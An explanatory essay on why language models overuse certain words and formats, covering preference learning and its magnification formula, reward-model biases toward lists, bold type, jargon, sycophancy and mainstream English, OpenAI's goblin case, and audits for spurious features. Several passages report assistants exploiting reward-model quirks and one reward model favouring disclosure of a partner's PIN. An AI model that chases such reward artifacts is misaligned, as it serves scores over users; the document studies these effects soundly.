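Juzek and Ward found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any one variety of English. They checked the International Corpus of English, a collection of comparable texts from different countries, to test another explanation for the overuse. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* attributes this explanation to the journalist Alex Hern, who suggested in 2024 that words like "delve" may be more common in the varieties spoken by people who provide feedback, such as Nigerian English.

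The check is too small to settle the matter because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties. If "delve" is about as rare in general English as in the PubMed abstracts of 2020, each variety should contain about one use. A country whose writers used it twice as often would have about two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The corpus could reveal a very large difference, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

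The 2025 experiment doesn't test the hypothesis either. Nearly all of its participants were African, and it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward say they can't separate the effect of region from the effects of age or the rating task itself. Age could matter because raters tend to be young and most of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Showing the same pairs to people of different ages in several countries would separate the effects of age and region.

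Regional English could also enter a model through the example answers that human workers write. Contractors for InstructGPT wrote such examples as well as ranking answers. If a writer's ordinary English includes "delve", the word can reach the model through fine-tuning even if no rater prefers it. Finding that "delve" is common in Nigeria would therefore support the view that human workers contributed to its overuse, but it would not show that their preferences were responsible.

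The hypothesis also does not easily explain overuse in other languages. Models from five companies overuse the Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction, and Juzek listed overused words in each of 34 languages. A habit learned from English feedback might carry over to other languages, but African English is an unlikely direct source for a Mandarin construction.

### The base model's training text

The frequency of these words in the training text probably doesn't explain why ChatGPT overuses them. For the 2024 study, Juzek and Ward counted the 21 words in PubMed, a collection of preprint abstracts, a corpus consisting mostly of news, and Wikipedia. The words were far more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in any of the four. This evidence is indirect because nobody outside OpenAI knows the full training data, but the words are unlikely to be common in the rest of the data and rare in all four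 of these sources.

The Llama comparison is more direct evidence, since the instruct model was built from the base model and both learned from the same pretraining text. The increase in "nuanced" from about one use to about 90 therefore came from later training. Some overuse does start in pretraining, however. The base models that Juzek and colleagues tested already overused "suggest", and the pretraining text also determines which words later training can easily strengthen.

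Training text alone also doesn't easily explain the recent history of "delve". *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction. Use of "delve" in these papers spiked in 2024 and had declined by 2026. The paper's preferred explanation is that newer models stopped producing particular words. According to the paper, writers are unlikely to have caused the decline by learning to delete "delve", because only some of the well-known AI words declined.

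Web text presumably contains more "delve" now than in 2022, so a model that only reproduced its training text would have kept using the word. If raters had come to dislike "delve", as Juzek and Ward's Indian participants apparently had, ordinary preference learning could have stopped the model using it. Developers could just as well have removed the word from their fine-tuning examples or penalised it directly.

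## How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Preference learning can exaggerate raters' preferences. Suppose raters choose the version of an answer with a certain word 52.4% of the time, as in Juzek and Ward's second experiment. An assistant trained only to maximize its score would use that version every time. The penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this, but the weaker the penalty, the stronger the habit.

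### Working out the magnification

The Bradley-Terry formula, turned round, converts a win rate into a difference in score:

gap = ln(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096

RLHF then looks for the assistant that maximises

average reward − β × average of log(new probability / starting probability)

Both averages run over the new assistant's answers, and the second term is the penalty, with strength β. For each unit of probability added to an answer, the first term rises by the answer's reward and the penalty rises by β × [log(new probability / starting probability) + 1]. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so the difference between these two increases must be the same for every answer to a prompt. Solving for the new probability gives the formula already used for typicality bias, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward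 / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

For two versions of an answer that differ only in one feature, everything else cancels:

new odds = starting odds × e^(gap / β)

The odds are the chance of the favoured version divided by the chance of the other. For a gap of 0.096, the formula gives:

| β | Odds multiplied by | A 1% chance becomes | A 10% chance becomes | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
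| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% | 23% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.5% | 43% | 87% |
| 0.03 | 25 | 20% | 73% | 96% |

The exaggeration comes from optimizing for a high score. Imitating the chosen answers would have almost no effect by comparison. If a word appears in 1% of all answers, and answers containing it are chosen 52.4% of the time, it appears in about 1.05% of the chosen answers. A model that copies those answers faithfully will use the word about that often.

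The table also helps to explain why only some of the raters' many slight preferences become conspicuous. At β = 0.05, a version that the model would have written half the time becomes 1.7 times as common, while one it would have written 1% of the time becomes 6.5 times as common. The same preference therefore produces a much larger relative rise in a word that was unusual in its context. But if the starting model almost never uses a word, even a 25-fold increase leaves it rare, and fine-tuning would have to introduce the word before a slight preference could make it common.

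### What the calculation assumes

These multipliers are right only if the reward model has learned the gap exactly and applies it in every context, developers don't rescale the scores, and training continues to the optimum. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used a β of 0.1 for DPO and started at 0.01 for PPO, a common RLHF algorithm. At 0.01 the formula gives a multiplier of about 15,000, which a short training run is unlikely to reach. The formula shows the direction and strength of training's push, but it is a poor forecast of how often a word will appear.

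The gap of 0.096 also applies to whole abstracts, not single words. If ten words contributed equally to it, each word would have a gap of 0.0096, and its multipliers would be only 1.10, 1.21 and 1.38.

The calculation also works backwards, from a word's increase in use to the preference needed to produce it. Llama's instruct model used "underscore" 29 times as often as its base model did. For preference learning alone to cause this increase, answers containing the word would have to win about 58% of comparisons at β = 0.1, 54% at 0.05 and 52.5% at 0.03. The last figure is as large as the whole preference that Juzek and Ward measured for abstracts full of such words. If their measurement is a fair guide, either Llama's penalty was even weaker or fine-tuning caused part of the increase.

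### How few pairs a reward model needs

The calculation assumes the reward model already has a gap. To find out how easily a reward model acquires one, Zhang and colleagues planted a preference for lists or bold type in its training data. They started from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored several models' answers to each prompt, and selected 71,600 pairs with clearly different scores. They deleted every pair that contained the format being tested, then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the format and the rejected one was the same text without it.

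The test used another 200 pairs for each format, and the two versions in each pair again differed only in formatting. The table shows how often the reward model scored the formatted version higher.

| Planted pairs as a share of the data | Lists score higher | Bold type scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

The smallest dose, 0.14%, was at most about 100 pairs, but it gave the reward model a clear bias toward lists. The responses in each pair differed only in format, and the list was always preferred. The same number of ordinary pairs, whose responses differ in many ways at once, would probably have a much weaker effect.

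These percentages can't go into the Bradley-Terry formula, because they count how often one score exceeds another, not by how much. A reward model that had perfectly learned a 52.4% human preference would score the favoured version 0.096 higher in every pair, so that version would have the higher score 100% of the time. A reward model can therefore look far more one-sided than its raters without having exaggerated their preference. Training exaggerates the preference later, by exploiting the difference in scores.

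Zhang and colleagues also tested existing judges on pairs of this kind. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type in 89.5% of cases and the version with emoji in about 87%, with ties counting half. FsfairX, an open reward model, preferred bold type even more often, in 95.5% of cases, but preferred emoji in only 15%. The planting experiment covered only lists and bold type, so it doesn't show how few pairs would produce a preference for emoji.

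In ordinary comparisons judged by people on LMArena, 7.6% of preferred answers had bold type, compared with 4.5% of the others. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 43% and 17%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preference for formatting is usually stronger than people's. That seems likely, but the two sets of answers came from different models and prompts, and people never judged the minimal pairs.

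### From a biased score to a biased assistant

Zhang and colleagues then trained assistants with a reward model that had both formats planted in its data (0.7% bold type and 1.4% lists). All the assistants began from the same fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, which rarely used bold type. The last two rows show published models that other groups trained from the same starting point with their own reward models.

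| Assistant | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27% |
| One round of DPO | 4.2% | 45% |
| Three rounds of DPO | 27% | 56% |
| PPO | 23% | 47% |
| Published model, several rounds of DPO | 42% | 49% |
| Published model, PPO | 8% | 57% |

All the DPO runs used the assistant's own answers, sampled and then ranked by the reward model. With a single round, the answers all come from the starting model. With three rounds, each new batch comes from the latest assistant, so a format that has just become more common appears in more of the next pairs. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the starting model in the penalty with the latest assistant after each round. The penalty then no longer restrains the total drift, and in theory the multipliers compound:

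odds after k rounds = starting odds × e^(k × gap / β)

In practice, the rounds compounded less than this. The first round gave about as much bold type as the single-round run, which multiplied the odds by about 12. Over all three rounds the odds rose about 99-fold, so the second and third rounds together multiplied them by only about eight.

One of the two published models used bold type in 42% of its answers, more than any of the deliberately biased assistants, even though nobody planted pairs in the data for either model's reward model. Ordinary preference data can evidently produce the habit too. Without a three-round run that used a cleaned reward model, it is hard to say how much of the 27% came from the planted pairs.

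Zhang and colleagues did make such a comparison in a separate experiment, where they ran one round of DPO on Meta's instruct version of Llama 3, which already used both formats heavily. All four reward models, including the one without planted pairs, increased the use of both formats, and the reward model with extra bold type in its data increased bold type more.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the assistant, by generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This best-of-n method raised the share of answers with bold type from 43% with one candidate to 52% with 256, and the share with lists from 57% to 64%. These are modest rises for so many candidates. Many sets of 256 presumably included both formatted and plain answers, so something other than formatting usually determined which answer scored highest.

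A rising benchmark score may hide such a habit. Over the three rounds, the assistant's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10% to 33%. Some of this was surely real improvement, but some may have come from formatting, because the judge was GPT-4, which also rates answers with bold type higher.

### When reward models like what people dislike

People partly share the taste for formatting. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues looked for features on which people and reward models disagree, testing length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to increase it, then rewrote each result to take it back out. Both versions in a pair had therefore been rewritten and shared the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

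On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's, but the change of sign matters more, because noise in human judgements can weaken a correlation but wouldn't reverse it.

The four reward models had all been trained on the same preference dataset, which partly explains their biases. In a sample of 2,500 of its pairs, answers with jargon won 54.4% of the time against answers without it, and answers with lists won 65.5% of the time against answers without them. Technical terms may accompany real expertise in ordinary answers, so a slight preference for them is reasonable. In the test pairs, the jargon added nothing and people often rejected it, but the reward models still scored it favorably. The models' preferences differed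 from people's in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but in only 12.6% of the pairs for lists, which people and models favored about equally.

One group of people judged the test pairs and another made the choices in the training data, so some of the disagreement could be between the two groups.

### Teaching a reward model with counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, adding artificial pairs that break the link between a feature and winning. They started with training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer and left the chosen answer unchanged. This gave the reward models training examples in which the answer with the feature was rejected.

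The average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the reward models originally favored these two features no more than people did.

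Adding artificial pairs could work for single words, and unlike swapping labels, it leaves the original judgements unchanged. In the toy dataset, "arguably" won 12 of its 16 contests. Adding eight pairs in which it loses would bring it to 12 of 24. Adding many more would teach the reward model to penalize the word even where it fits, so an auditor should count the contests first and add only enough pairs to balance them.

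Deleting the affected pairs is a cruder remedy. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with bold type or lists from a fuller version of their dataset, they lost 57% of it, and the reward model's accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. They had more success with a reward model that scores quality and formatting separately and is trained to keep the quality score uncorrelated with formatting. It gave the response with bold type the higher score in only 50.5% of test pairs, compared with 89% without the correction, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

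Rare features made this harder, because a batch of training examples with no bold type provides no information about how bold type correlates with the score. Sorting the pairs by format and skipping the correction for batches without bold type solved most of the problem. The same problem would be worse for a word that occurs in one answer in a thousand.

### Tastes that the labels did not supply

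A reward model usually starts as a language model, and its scores partly reflect that original model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabulary as an answer. An earlier study had found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

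The difference held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Relative to each other, the Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The Llama and Gemma language models' own probabilities differed in the same way, even before the models were trained as assistants.

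Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start. With about 77,000 preference pairs, it narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In runs with a different dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, remained distinct even then.

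If a reward model partly scores words by their probability under the language model it came from, its score contains a bonus for typical text. Zhang's separate study of typicality bias proposed that annotators contributed the same bonus. The reward model's bonus would likewise make an assistant's likely words even likelier, even if no rater preferred typical text. This connection is an inference, because Christian and colleagues tested short answers to questions about values, not the choice between "show" and "underscore" within a paragraph, and they didn't train assistants with their reward models.

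Reward models may also favour the writing of particular language models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how characteristic an answer was of a given model:

style score for model m = log-probability per byte under m − median of the same figure under the other models

A positive score means the answer is more probable under that model than under its peers. The researchers calculated these scores for ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on 4,800 answers and compared them with the scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some with absolute values between 0.2 and 0.4, positive for certain language models and negative for others.

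Fein and colleagues interpret this as style contaminating the reward. Quality could also be the cause, since the answers came from 24 models of different abilities, and good answers may resemble one model's writing more than another's. A fairer test would have several models express the same content and compare the scores. If the effect remains, an assistant could gain reward by adopting words that another model uses often, even though no labeler singled them out.

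Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can create a bias against them. Fein and colleagues took correct answers to mathematics questions, averaging 171 words, and had a model pad them to an average of 477. An older reward model chose the correct answer over an incorrect one more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Subtracting a single direction from the reward models' internal activity reduced both biases, but Fein and colleagues classify sensitivity to style as a bias that such a simple correction can't remove.

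### Tracing the goblins to a reward

OpenAI's goblin case is one of the few published cases in which the developer could examine every step, from the reward to users' conversations. But the explanation is OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't inspect the data behind it.

OpenAI began investigating in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. It checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes phrases that users of various models later reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

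When the words became still more common with GPT-5.4, OpenAI broke the figures down by the personality that users had selected. One option, "Nerdy", came with an instruction to be playful and "undercut pretension". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Relative to all other responses, the rate of mentions was

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78 times as high

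An overall count would have hidden this concentration, as it would any skew tied to a particular prompt. The ratio doesn't prove that training caused the pattern, because an instruction to be playful encourages playful metaphors, and users who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI acknowledged that the instruction explained part of the pattern.

OpenAI next used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the rewards for answers its models had generated during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with either word higher on average in 76.2% of the datasets.

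This percentage is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, so it can't go into the magnification formula. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that fits is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 1.3% of the time. The same percentage across more datasets would be stronger evidence.

Comparing answers to the same task controls for the task's subject but not for playfulness. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could test whether the word itself raised the reward by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" and scoring the answers again.

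The goblin case supports the view that a reward can create a verbal habit by accident, but it doesn't show that human raters liked goblins. Mother Jones explains the training in terms of high rankings from human evaluators, but OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether people, a model or written criteria determined the Nerdy reward.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but it found that use of the two words rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without that instruction.

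We would expect a proportional rise if training increased the words' odds by a similar factor everywhere. Suppose the word "goblin" appeared in 78 of every 10,000 Nerdy answers and one of every 10,000 others. If both rates tripled, Nerdy would still account for two thirds of the mentions, so a breakdown by personality would look unchanged. But the great majority of users, who had never chosen Nerdy, would see the word three times as often.

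Murray and colleagues found that models responded to irrelevant features of a prompt, such as formal vocabulary. Here, by contrast, the behaviour appeared even without a relevant feature, the instruction to be nerdy. In both cases, the training data did little to teach the model which prompts should trigger the behaviour. For example, the Nerdy reward did not penalise mentions of goblins in ordinary answers.

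OpenAI describes a second route, through the reuse of a model's own answers. Reinforcement learning produces many answers, and developers select some of them as fine-tuning examples for later models. If the reward has made goblins more common in those answers, the next model learns to mention them too by imitating those examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". Further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

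Copying alone shouldn't make a habit grow, because a model that imitates a random sample of its predecessor's answers should use a word about as often as the predecessor did. But copying can pass the habit to a model that never received the reward. It can also bring the habit into ordinary conversation if answers written under the Nerdy instruction end up among general training examples.

The word keeps spreading only if something favours it again in each generation, such as the same reward or a filter that keeps only high-scoring answers. The multipliers then compound, as they do in repeated rounds of DPO. With a gap of 0.096 and a β of 0.1, a word used in one answer per 1,000 would appear in about 2.6 per 1,000 after one generation, 6.8 after two, 18 after three and 45 after four. A habit could therefore go unnoticed for several releases and then seem to appear suddenly.

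GPT-5.5 is some evidence for this loop. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. But GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI identified the cause, so the faulty reward may still have been in use. OpenAI doesn't report how common the creature words were in the fine-tuning data compared with any reference corpus, or what happened when it retrained a model without them. Its evidence can't separate the effects of the reused answers and the reward.

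### Repair and outside evidence

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. The retirement could explain most of that drop even if the model itself didn't change. If former Nerdy users began to see goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, the overall rate would fall by about two thirds. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples with creature words. Its account gives no figures for a model trained after both changes.

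These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Such an instruction suppresses the habit without removing it. OpenAI also published a command that lets users delete the instruction. According to Mother Jones, Wired had reported the instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

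There is some independent evidence that the habit existed. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post published around the time of the Wired report, quotes the operators of LMArena, who plotted how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" on their site and confirmed the habit. They had not instructed the models to avoid mentioning creatures. This supports OpenAI's description of the habit, but not its explanation of the cause.

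The blog post's tests mostly failed to reproduce the habit. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it didn't mention goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The author at first took this as evidence that training with feedback wasn't the cause, but accepted OpenAI's explanation when it appeared.

The tests were too small and poorly suited to the habit of using goblins as metaphors for other things, such as ovens. If a word appears in 1% of answers, about 90% of ten-answer samples won't contain it. One commenter asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour, then told it that he liked its goblins, and reported that they turned up in every other reply. This is only an anecdote, but it is a reason to test with playful instructions as well as bare questions.

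Researchers outside OpenAI can't rerun its training, but they can reward a similar habit in an open model and see where it spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how behaviour learned under one instruction carries over to others, includes such an experiment with goblins. The prompts in the experiment include "You are a helpful assistant", the opening of the Nerdy instruction, a string of random text and OpenAI's ban on mentioning creatures.

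## Telling a bias from a legitimate preference

When OpenAI searched its training data for creature words, it treated the uses of "goblin" as a fault but accepted most uses of "frog". Making that distinction requires a standard for judging the uses as well as a way to count them. Several standards are in use, and applying them to the same feature can lead to different conclusions.

### Four standards applied to bulleted lists

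One standard is whether the skew departs from what users want. A skew toward lists is mostly fine by this standard, since Community Alignment's annotators strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, although a minority leaned the other way.

Another question is whether raters prefer responses with the feature even when it doesn't improve the answer. Whether it helps depends on the content. Numbered steps help someone follow a recipe, but splitting an argument into bullets can remove the words that connect its points. If raters prefer the bulleted version despite that loss, the labels are rewarding the appearance of organisation.

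A skew can also favour one group's language. Lists belong to no dialect, so they pass, but a preference for mainstream grammar might not.

Finally, training on a preference can make outputs uniform even if every label is right. If 60% of readers want a list and 40% want prose, an assistant that always gives the majority's choice will never write prose. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, three rounds of DPO doubled the share of answers with lists. A developer could defend that increase on the grounds that most users want lists, and could also object to it because it makes answers more alike.

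### Why statistics can't settle the question

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually detailed audit for spurious features. The team collected 2.8 million texts with real-world verdicts on them, such as upvotes, prizes and editors' picks, and trained models to predict the verdicts.

Such models can succeed for trivial reasons. In data from the New Yorker's caption contest, a classifier separated the editors' finalists from other entries with an AUC of 0.996. The finalists came from the magazine's own system, which used curly quotation marks, while the other entries had straight ones or none. A first round of cleaning, mostly of quotation marks and dashes, lowered the AUC to 0.730.

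Spangher and colleagues call a feature spurious if it predicts the verdict because of the text's context or how someone captured or selected it, rather than the text's quality. Quotation marks are an easy case. Length is harder, because a longer story may also be a better one. They argue that no statistic calculated from the texts, features and labels can decide such a case. Tests can only show what a feature measures. Even with a complete diagram of causes, someone would still have to argue that a particular cause has nothing to do with quality.

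### Tests that separate quality from surface

In a scrambling test, an auditor shuffles the words of every answer and tries again to predict the labels. Shuffling destroys the argument but keeps the length, vocabulary and punctuation, so if the labels are still predictable, the prediction must rest on those features. The preference may still be legitimate, since raters may have good reason to prefer a lawyer's answer that cites specific statutes, and the words of those citations remain after shuffling. The test is also of limited use for a word like "crucial", which remains after shuffling whether or not it made the answer better.

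If word count and the number of headings account for most of the variation in a judge's scores for "thoroughness", those scores mostly measure length and formatting. Spangher and colleagues flag a feature when such surface measures explain more than half of its variance.

An auditor can check whether answers with a feature still win more often when compared only with answers of similar length, or only within prompts on one subject. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this kind of test to Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors vote on answers from two models. Bold type was associated with winning in all 14 subjects they examined, so a few subjects where bold suits the content can't explain the overall result. When they sorted prompts by task, using rough keyword rules, the association held in eight of nine tasks. The exception was translation,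 where the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

**Rewriting.** The most direct test is to rewrite a text so that only the feature changes. Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether a language model could tell if a rewritten example kept its correct label, using 1,350 examples that several people had labelled, but preference pairs have no correct label to check against. Spangher and colleagues exclude free rewriting because, they argue, people respond to qualities they can't name, so nobody can verify that an edit preserved those qualities. They only delete material that they can list in advance, such as automatic notices and web links, or rebuild all the texts from their sources in the same way. That seems too strict for single words, because a reader can check whether replacing "underscores" with "shows" changed anything else.

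Judging should be blind, meaning that the judge doesn't know which version contains the feature or what the test is for. In the experiment for *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward asked participants only which summary they preferred overall, and randomized which summary appeared on the left. It is hard to keep judges blind when a word is as famous as "delve".

### Planting a fault to test the audit

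To find out whether their audit worked, Spangher and colleagues added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes in a Reddit dataset and 15% of the unpopular ones. By itself the mark predicts popularity with an AUC of

0.5 + (0.55 − 0.15) / 2 = 0.70

They then wrote two criteria that a language model could use to score jokes, both of which detected the mark. They stated this openly in one and disguised it in the other as a point of craft, "typographic closure after the punchline". Two genuine criteria served as controls.

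| Test | Disguised mark | Open mark | Genuine: the joke has a clear reveal | Genuine: the point is quotable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on scrambled jokes | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Variance explained by surface measures | 89% | 100% | 5% | 3% |
| Correlation with a classifier that sees only short runs of characters | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AUC overall → among jokes alike in having the mark or not | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.71 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

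The scrambling test did not detect the mark because shuffling moved it away from the end of the joke. The other three tests detected both versions, but the surface measures included an indicator for the mark, and the last test sorted the jokes by it. Only the character classifier detected the mark without having it specified in advance, as an auditor searching for an unknown habit would need to do.

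The character classifier also needs a pattern to be fairly common to detect it. In 141,644 titles of proposed code changes, it picked out "[WIP]", for "work in progress", which appeared in 1,848 titles. It missed an automatic notice that appeared in 85 titles and often revealed the outcome. A check of listed phrases found the notice. Projects had accepted 19% of the changes with the notice and 86% of the rest.

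The audit flagged none of 112 genuine criteria as spurious. However, its statistical tests flagged only six of the 68 criteria that the researchers counted as spurious. The other 62 depended on a language model's judgment of whether each criterion concerned the quality of the work. The 68 were apparently labeled spurious by the same kind of judgment, so the labels are not an independent check on the model. The nine planted test criteria are better evidence, because the model classified all of them correctly without being given the answers.

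Spangher and colleagues also specified tests they haven't yet run. One would check whether a feature that predicts verdicts in one period also predicts them in another, which would be useful for vocabulary that goes in and out of fashion.

Subtracting the influence of 70 spurious features lowered the full model's AUC for story upvotes from 0.792 to 0.737, and subtracting 58 lowered it for jokes from 0.747 to 0.641. Some of the drop may reflect real quality that correlated with length or layout, so Spangher and colleagues treat the lower figures as minimums.

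### Annotators and users

Juzek and Ward call a model misaligned for a group of people when its output doesn't match their opinions, values or expectations. By that definition, a model's use of "delve" could suit the workers who rated its answers but not the customers who read them. The workers are often in the Global South, while most published complaints come from the Global North. Juzek and Ward leave open whether developers should intervene. For developers who do, they suggest recruiting a wider range of raters or rebalancing the data afterwards.

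To show that annotators and ordinary users have different preferences, a study would need to give both groups the same pairs to compare. Juzek and Ward had no comparison group of ordinary users. When public voting sites conflict with annotated datasets, the prompts and answers differ as well as the people, so the conflict may not be due to the people.

Some evidence suggests that different judges reward different qualities. Spangher and colleagues compared the criteria that predict whether committees give an academic paper a prize with those that predict how often the whole field cites it. The two rankings of criteria correlated at only 0.47, though neither group is obviously wrong about what makes a good paper.

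### Reward models and African American English

The audit by Spangher and colleagues listed "non-idiomatic English and grammatical slips" among the spurious features for the acceptance of academic papers. Many reviewers would consider such errors a legitimate matter of quality. The distinction matters more when the supposed slips are the regular grammar of a dialect.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American English. They took 1,843 examples from a standard benchmark, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and used fixed rules to translate them from mainstream American English into African American English. For instance, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" One reward model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" for the original question, but reversed that order for the translation.

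All 17 models agreed less often with the benchmark's labels after translation, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was significant for 12 of them. The model that gave away the PIN was not one of those 12, so that example is not very typical.

The models also scored the mainstream English version of an answer 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations higher than its African American English translation. They did so even when the prompt was in African American English, so an assistant trained on these scores would learn to reply in mainstream English whichever dialect the user wrote in.

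On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, mostly tweets, six models significantly preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the African American one, and two had no clear preference, by the published figures. These texts had no prompts and were unlike an assistant's answers, which could explain the difference. The rule-based translations may also have contributed to it. Speakers who checked one set of the rules rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so the reward models may have given lower scores to clumsy text as well as to dialect.

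In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard English and African American English, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight of the models gave significantly different scores depending on the dialect, but the differences were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the question was in standard English, while answers to logic and planning problems scored higher when it was in African American English.

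These results don't contradict those of Mire and colleagues, because Yang varied the dialect of the question, not the answer. This matters for training because a penalty for the question's dialect cancels out if it is the same for both answers, while a penalty on answers in dialect doesn't.

Yang also had the reward models score isolated pieces of words, and those that occurred only in the dialect texts scored higher on average. But pieces like "wanna" and "lil" were compared with ones like "Calculate" and "regardless", which have different meanings, so the comparison is weak evidence about dialect.

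Some of reward models' preference for mainstream English may come from the language models they are built on. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested assigned a higher probability to a mainstream continuation, even after a passage in African American English. In a multiple-choice version, most still favoured the mainstream continuation, but Gemma-3 chose the African American English one 63.4% of the time.

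Whether an assistant should answer in the user's dialect is a separate question. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A reward model that favors replies in standard English may therefore match what many of these users prefer. But a reward model that judges safety less accurately in their dialect serves them worse by any measure.

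### Style control in arena rankings

Public arenas rank models by visitors' votes, so they have to decide whether a win that is partly due to bold type should count. In 2024, LMArena addressed this with style control, which uses the regression with authorship described earlier but reports the models' strengths instead of the effects of the features. The adjusted ranking estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

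Zilinskas and colleagues updated this work with 137,293 French votes and added measures of vocabulary and sentence structure. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature raises an answer's odds of winning, after controlling for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | By itself | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
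| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% (not significant) |
| Varied vocabulary | – | – | 16.8% |

An 11% rise in the odds raises an even chance of winning to about 52.6%. The effect of lists nearly disappears, because answers with lists also tend to be longer and have more bold type. *RSI Arena* (2026) found the opposite order in a much smaller set of 795 votes, where lists had a larger coefficient than bold type or length. The preference for lists evidently depends on the site, the models and the other variables in the regression.

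The vocabulary result is based on how many different words an answer uses within a stretch of 50 words. Visitors preferred more variety, but a varied answer can still contain an overused word, such as "nuanced" when the last ten answers also used it.

The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's live leaderboard applies its own style control by default, which moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first.

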